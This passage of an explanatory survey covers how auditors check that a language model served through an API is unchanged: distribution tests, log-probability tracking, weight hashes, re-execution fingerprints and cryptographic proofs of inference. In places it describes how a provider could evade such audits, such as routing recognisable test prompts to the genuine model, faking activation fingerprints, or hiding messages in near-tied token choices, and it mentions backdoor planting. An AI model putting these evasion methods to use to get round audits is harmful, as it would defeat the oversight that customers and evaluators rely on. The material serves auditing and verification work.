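The type of model also matters. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that an efficient defender can protect a model against a hidden trigger if the model belongs to a class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. This is also true of some other classes, but not all.

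### Comparing random answers

Most language models choose each token at random, so two different answers to the same prompt don't prove that two models differ. An auditor has to compare the distributions of answers. A two-sample test does this as follows:

1. Send the same prompts to both models several times and collect the answers.
2. Compute a number that measures how far apart the two collections are.
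3. Mix all the answers, split them at random into two new collections and compute the number again. Repeat this many times.
4. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a number at least as large as the original one, conclude that the models differ.

If the models are the same, the original split is another random split, so the test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference.

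Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to commercial APIs, the interfaces through which programs send prompts to a model, and found that a simple measure of distance called the maximum mean discrepancy works well. Let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which answers y and y′ have the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy is the average of k over pairs of answers within the first collection, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average over pairs with one answer from each.

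For example, suppose one model answers "yes" 50% of the time, another answers "yes" 90% of the time, and both otherwise answer "no". Two answers from the first model match with probability 0.5, two answers from the second match with probability 0.82, and an answer from the first matches an answer from the second with probability 0.5. The discrepancy is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 · 0.5 = 0.32.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues compared five open models with altered versions. Some were quantised, and others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The models continued 25 short extracts from Wikipedia. With ten continuations per extract, each up to 50 tokens long, the median power (the probability of detecting an alteration) was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

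The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code, which has little to do with Wikipedia. As in the previous section's experiments, fine-tuning on one subject changed the model's answers on others.

The measure can miss differences between models because it compares each position separately. Suppose one model answers "A A" or "B B" with equal probability, and another answers "A B" or "B A" with equal probability. Both choose A half the time at each position, so the discrepancy is 0, although the models never give the same answer. Other measures don't have this problem, but they need far more samples.

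In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies served four Llama models. They compared each endpoint's answers with those from Meta's published weights, run at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged the 11 endpoints that differed from both. Each test cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. The test does not identify the cause of a difference, which could be quantisation, a different sampling method or another model.

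### Substituting only some of the answers

A provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. The discrepancy is a squared distance, so replacing a share ρ of the answers produces ρ² times the discrepancy of replacing them all. Replacing 20% therefore produces 4% of the full discrepancy, and an auditor needs roughly 25 times as many samples. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the effect in simulations with a 70-billion-parameter model. When 20% of the answers came from the model's 8-bit version, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate.

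Simpler methods had trouble even when every answer came from the quantised version. Classifiers trained to tell the quantised version's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Setting the temperature to 0, so that a model always picks its most likely token, does not allow an exact comparison either. Over 100 prompts, Cai and colleagues never got exactly the same output from commercial services as from their own copies of the models.

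Honest providers also differ in their temperatures, system prompts and methods of discouraging repetition, often without documenting them. An auditor who compares them with a single reference setting may accuse an honest provider, but allowing for every reasonable setting may mean missing real substitutions. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) calibrated two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, on a range of honest settings. With 200 requests for short answers, neither test detected a provider that replaced 10% of the answers.

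Mei and colleagues' own test needs the weights of the claimed model, but only text from the provider. It calculates how surprising each answer is under the claimed model:

z = Σ(surprise of the token − expected surprise) / √(Σ variance),

where the surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, and the sums run over the answer's tokens. The test picks the temperature at which the z scores of all 200 answers add up to about 0. This absorbs most honest differences, since they shift all the answers together. A substitute model instead produces individual answers that remain surprising, so the test counts the answers with z above 3. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, more than seven such answers out of 200 count as evidence of substitution.

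The table gives the test's power when a provider replaces 10% of that model's answers.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, independent provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Related model that uses only part of its weights for each token | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller, cheaper model of the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Model from another developer | 100% | 100% |

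The false-alarm rate never exceeded 7% across 26 honest endpoints. The zero in the table shows how much can depend on deployment details. For long answers from the developer's platform, the test's power was at most 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced.

With short answers, the test also rarely flagged endpoints with 4-bit weights. It flagged a provider, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. So the test can flag a provider that hasn't changed the model and can miss one that has changed the weights.

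### Identifying the model

Another approach is to find which known model an endpoint most resembles. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, collected one-token answers from 165 models for less than $35 and compared their distributions. With about 120 queries, the method's equal error rate was 10.6%, meaning that at the threshold where the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate, both were 10.6%. With the full set of questions, the equal error rate fell to 7.3%.

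*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method, LLMmap, to 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers. Eleven did not match the advertised model. In a trial with known substitutions, LLMmap missed 5% of them and the test by Gao and colleagues missed about 19%.

An identification test can match a model correctly and still miss a large drop in performance. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the official model, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model but cut the reasoning it does before answering. Identification methods are often designed to ignore small changes to a model, so they are unsuitable for checking that nothing has changed.

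### Tracking a model over time

An auditor can check whether a model has changed by comparing its current answers with its past ones, without a reference copy. Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, which reveal much more than the text. If a transformer's activation functions are analytic, its output probabilities for any fixed prompt are analytic functions of its weights, so a random change to the weights almost certainly changes those probabilities.

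In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used the single letter "x" as their prompt and requested one token of output. Log-probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the researchers averaged them over several requests and applied a two-sample test to the averages. They tried the method on 290 variants of five small models, made by fine-tuning, pruning or adding random noise.

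The table compares three methods. The second column gives the average chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Changed model scores higher | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Test by Gao and colleagues | 67.0% | $146 |

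The log-probability method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was less reliable for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the four providers they contacted confirmed a change, though one said it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

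In a later paper, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, showed how to detect small changes from text alone. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. At temperature τ, a token whose logit is g higher than its only rival's has the probability

1/(1 + e^(−g/τ)).

With τ = 0.01, two tied tokens each have a probability of 50%. If a small change to the weights raises one token's logit by 0.05, its probability rises to 99.3%. On a prompt where one token's logit leads by 1, the same change has no visible effect, because that token's probability is almost exactly 100% before and after.

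To find such prompts, they send many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those whose answers differ. They found at least one for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. With five of these prompts, which cost about $2 per year to run, a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one 90% of the time. The figure was still 87% after a single step of fine-tuning.

They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. For one of the eight, the provider's changelog confirms that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

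These methods react to almost any change, including harmless ones. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a test that lets the auditor choose how much change to tolerate in a particular behaviour, such as the toxicity of the answers. The test checks the evidence as answers come in while keeping the false-alarm rate under control, and it can detect changes with a few hundred prompts.

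### What a passed test shows

If a deterministic model gives 3,000 matching answers, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs of this kind give a different output, but not that the model is unchanged. To claim exact equivalence from queries alone, the auditor would have to test every allowed input or know that the networks belong to a class, such as those with polynomial activations, for which testing a limited set of inputs would reveal any difference.

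For a language model, the strength of the evidence from a passed test depends on the test's power against the change in question. If a test has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 77%, an unchanged model passes 95% of the time and a changed one 23% of the time, so a pass multiplies by about 4 the odds that the model is unchanged. If the power is 5%, as it was when Cai and colleagues replaced a fifth of the answers, both models pass equally often and a pass is no evidence that the model is unchanged. Anyone who reports a passed test should therefore state which changes the test could have detected, and how reliably.

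These calculations assume that the provider treats the auditor's queries like any others. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. The prompt "x" would be just as easy to recognise. Auditors can reduce this risk by drawing their prompts from ordinary use, but a provider can still switch models after the test. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the period they measured.

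## Checking a claim that a deployed model is unchanged

A provider that calls its model unchanged may mean any of three things:

- **Same weights:** the server uses the same file of weights as before.
- **Same computation:** the weights, software and settings together still give the same output, or the same output probabilities, for every input. This is exact equivalence.
- **Same behaviour:** the answers are as good and as safe as before, though not necessarily identical.

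Unchanged weights guarantee the same computation only if the software and settings are also unchanged. The same computation always gives the same behaviour, but a model can behave much as before even after its weights and exact outputs have changed. The query tests in the previous section use only the model's outputs, but someone with more access can check the weights and the computation directly.

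### Comparing weight files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same hash. If an auditor records the hash of a model's weights during testing and the file on the server later has the same hash, it is the same file for all practical purposes. The hardness theorems don't matter here, because computing a hash takes only one pass through the file.

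A hash can also serve as a commitment. The provider publishes the hash but not the weights, and can't later substitute other weights that match it. Many systems use a Merkle tree, which hashes the file in blocks, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. With about a million blocks, 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular block belongs to the committed file.

Even if the file on disk matches the original, the server may be loading a different one. The hash can also change when the function hasn't, because swapping two units or saving the same numbers in another format changes it. Sorting the units into a standard order before hashing avoids most false alarms from reordering.

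### Certificates for different weights

Equivalence is hard to check only when the weights differ but the provider claims the function is the same. This can happen for ordinary engineering reasons. For example, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) rotates the vectors inside a language model before rounding its weights to 8 bits. The rotation changes nearly every weight, but the model computes the same function until the weights are rounded.

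If the provider has changed the weights in a way that should preserve the function, it can give the checker the transformation it used, which may be a permutation, a list of scaling factors or a rotation matrix. For a layer of 1,000 units, a permutation is a list of 1,000 numbers. The checker applies the transformation to the old weights and compares the result with the new ones. A match proves that the networks are equivalent over the real numbers, but small numerical differences can remain. Scaling by 3, for example, can require rounding in floating-point arithmetic, although scaling by a power of 2 is normally exact.

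If no known symmetry connects the two sets of weights, the provider can run a complete verification program and hand over its proof. The proof divides the problem into cases by activation pattern. To prove that ReLU(2x) and 2ReLU(x) are equivalent, it needs four cases:

| ReLU(2x) | ReLU(x) | Why the outputs can't differ |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2x − 2x = 0 |
| Off | Off | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| On | Off | Requires 2x > 0 and −x ≥ 0; the first plus twice the second gives 0 > 0 |
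| Off | On | Requires −2x ≥ 0 and x > 0; the first plus twice the second gives 0 > 0 |

The checker only has to do the additions and doesn't rely on the solver being correct. But the number of cases can grow exponentially, as in branch and bound, and a proof with 2⁴⁰ cases of one kilobyte each would fill about a petabyte. Some pairs of networks have much shorter proofs, but not all do unless NP = coNP.

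A provider and a checker who exchange messages can avoid the long proof. In the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, a prover convinces a checker that the sum of a polynomial over all 2ⁿ settings of its n variables to 0 or 1 has a particular value. We translate "these networks differ" into a SAT formula and the formula into a polynomial g. NOT x becomes 1 − x, AND becomes multiplication, and x OR y becomes x + y − xy. The sum of g over these settings is the number of satisfying assignments, so the networks are equivalent exactly when the sum is 0.

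For the unsatisfiable formula (NOT x) AND (x OR y) AND (NOT y), the polynomial is

g(x, y) = (1 − x)(x + y − xy)(1 − y).

1. The prover adds up g over y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, x − x². The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 0.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 3, where x − x² is −6. The prover sends g(3, y) = −2(3 − 2y)(1 − y). The checker confirms that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to −6.
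3. The checker picks a random y, say 5, where the second polynomial is −56. The checker then calculates g(3, 5) directly, also gets −56, and accepts.

If the true sum were not 0, the prover would have to send a wrong polynomial in the first step. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points, so the random choice almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim, which the checker detects in the last step. In practice both sides calculate modulo a large prime. The checker does little work, but the prover has to add up 2ⁿ terms, which is impossible for a formula with 300 variables. The protocol is more useful for proving single outputs, as described below.

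### When the weights stay the same and the answers change

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models noticed that answers had become worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's incident record, confirms that it found the root causes and published a post-mortem on 17 September. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* and FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*, there were three faults:

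- A routing error related to the length of the context window affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A misconfiguration corrupted some of the output.
- A compiler error on Google's TPU chips affected the step that finds the most likely tokens.

Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The faults were in routing, configuration and compilation, so hashes of the weight files would have matched throughout. In the blog post *Anthropic*, Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Users had no direct way to check this claim.

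Differences are also common when several companies serve the same open model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies that serve Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools. These figures alone don't show whether the weights, the software or the settings differed. In other cases the model itself was different, as with the redirected Mistral requests in the previous section.

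### Running the model again

An auditor who has the weights and the full prompt can check an answer by repeating the calculation. This is much easier than deciding equivalence because it takes only one run of the model on one input. But even an honest provider's output may not match exactly. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 80 different answers, although the model always picked its most likely token.

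The same model can give different outputs for the same prompt, mainly because rounding depends on the order of additions, as described earlier. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size changes the shapes of the matrices, so the software may run a different GPU program that adds the numbers in another order. The resulting difference in rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs, and that can change all the text that follows.

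One remedy is GPU programs whose results don't depend on the batch size. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, cites a throughput loss of about 20% for an early version, though DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own version. *LLM-42* (2026) instead proposes generating tokens at full speed, recomputing them with a fixed input shape before releasing them, and going back if they don't match.

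Cankaya avoids both by recording the conditions of each run. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the following were fixed:

- the GPU model
- the software versions
- the number format
- the number of GPUs that share each layer
- the batch size.

Only the batch size normally changes while a server is running, so a provider would need to log only one extra number per step. Some integer-quantised models were exceptions because their software let parallel threads add to the same total in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor, and validated it on a full pass through a 4-billion-parameter model, so an auditor may not need the provider's hardware.

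Exact matching matters most if the provider might exploit a tolerance for small differences, for example by hiding messages in the choice between nearly tied tokens. It requires the provider to disclose its whole setup. Without that disclosure, the auditor has to allow for some differences.

### Re-execution with a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR compares tokens one at a time. Many serving programs sample a token by adding random noise to every logit and picking the token with the highest total. If the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, they add the same noise. Suppose the provider's totals for two tokens are 5.01 and 5.00, and rounding makes the auditor's totals 5.00 and 5.02. The provider picks the first token and the auditor picks the second, so the method records the gap of 0.02 between the auditor's totals. Gaps from a different model are often much larger.

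The auditor feeds the provider's text into the model, so one mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. More than 98% of tokens matched for honest providers. At 98%, a 300-token answer from an honest provider would contain about six mismatches, so the method averages the gaps instead of requiring a perfect match.

Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compares internal values. For each token, the provider compresses a vector of thousands of activations into a few numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix that both sides know. The auditor then checks how close these numbers are to those from a trusted copy of the model. The table gives the approximate number of tokens each method needed to separate altered models from honest ones almost perfectly. The key–value cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens.

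| Alteration | Comparing tokens | Comparing activations |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 300 | 2–4 |
| 8-bit key–value cache | 1,000–5,000 | 4–20 |

These results come from three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Token-DiFR could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the auditor allowed several types of GPU. Switching to another standard serving program changed that model's outputs about as much as the 8-bit cache did. An auditor therefore has to decide which differences count as a changed model before setting the threshold.

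*TOPLOC* describes an earlier fingerprint that takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens and made no errors in the paper's tests. Karvonen and colleagues report that it misses small changes such as quantisation because it uses a single threshold for all models.

Activation fingerprints also don't prove that the model wrote the text. A provider could generate an answer with a cheaper model and then run the real model over it to obtain valid fingerprints. This could save money because processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it. Comparing the answer's tokens with those the real model would choose under a shared seed detects the substitution, because many of them would differ.

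### Secure hardware

Re-execution doesn't help an ordinary customer of a closed model, who has neither the weights nor the hidden system prompt. One alternative is secure hardware, where a protected chip measures the software as it starts and signs the measurement. The customer, or a service that releases the key to the weights, then compares the measurement with the expected value. Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a sketch of such a scheme in June 2025, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

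This adds little running time compared with cryptographic proofs, but the customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. NVIDIA says the protection its H100 chips offer doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, and a provider has physical access to its own servers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that the approach requires particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. It also might not have revealed Anthropic's compiler error, because a chip can correctly report which program is running even if that program is faulty.

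### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a customer check an answer without having the weights or trusting the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. With each answer, it then supplies a proof that the committed weights produce this output from this prompt. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything else about the weights.

Solberg's system, Sable, uses the sumcheck protocol. Each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum, and the checker uses random factors to combine all the entries into a single sum. These sums have about as many terms as the model's own calculation has multiplications, so the prover avoids the exponential computation of proving equivalence. Sable uses lookup tables for steps such as softmax. A hash of the earlier messages replaces the checker's random choices, so the provider can send the proof as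 a single file.

The table compares four systems. Llama 4 Maverick is the largest model, although each token uses only about 16 billion of its parameters.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 41–50 times normal inference | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 71–93 times the normal time for processing the prompt | 18.8 MB |
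| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds | 8 MiB |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which also tested a much faster method. That method commits to all intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. It can miss a change that doesn't affect that path.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. By default, each proof covers one token, the most likely continuation of up to 1,024 tokens of text. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and accepts a truncated answer as a complete, shorter one. Sable covers the whole answer, including sampling and the decision to stop, but it isn't zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits open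 models.

The chance of forging a proof is negligible. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable's interactive protocol, although this doesn't rule out software bugs. The larger problem is that Sable and FlashProve both first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which changes its outputs. The most likely token differs between Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the usual 16-bit version at about 14% of positions, and the figure for FlashProve is 7–9%. A provider that adopted either system would therefore have to change its model first, and then prove that it kept serving the new version.

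Song's FlashProve-Next keeps the model's normal arithmetic. It records the computation and proves that randomly chosen parts are correct to within rounding error. If at least half of the computation is wrong, 105 random samples all miss the errors with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of passing. But with these settings, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong in every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 samples and makes proving about 6.6 times as much work.

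Each of these proofs covers an individual answer. If a hundred answers come with valid full proofs for the same commitment, the same weights produced all of them. Answers without proofs could have come from another model. The proofs also don't show that the deployed model is the one that underwent an earlier safety test unless the testers recorded the same commitment.

### Outside evaluators and legal definitions

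Outside evaluators sometimes have far more access than customers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. This access helps an evaluator judge how a model behaves at the time, but to apply the findings to a model the company serves later, someone has to establish that it is the same model, for example by comparing hashes.

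A model can also stay "the same" in law after its weights, computation and behaviour have all changed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider, with obligations under the EU's AI Act, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes this threshold as indicating a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

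The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. All its later training, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A company could therefore fine-tune its model until it answers most prompts differently and still correctly call it the same model under the guidelines. Compute is also a poor measure of how much a function has changed. Planting a backdoor can take very little training, while extensive retraining on similar data can leave most of a model's answers nearly unchanged.
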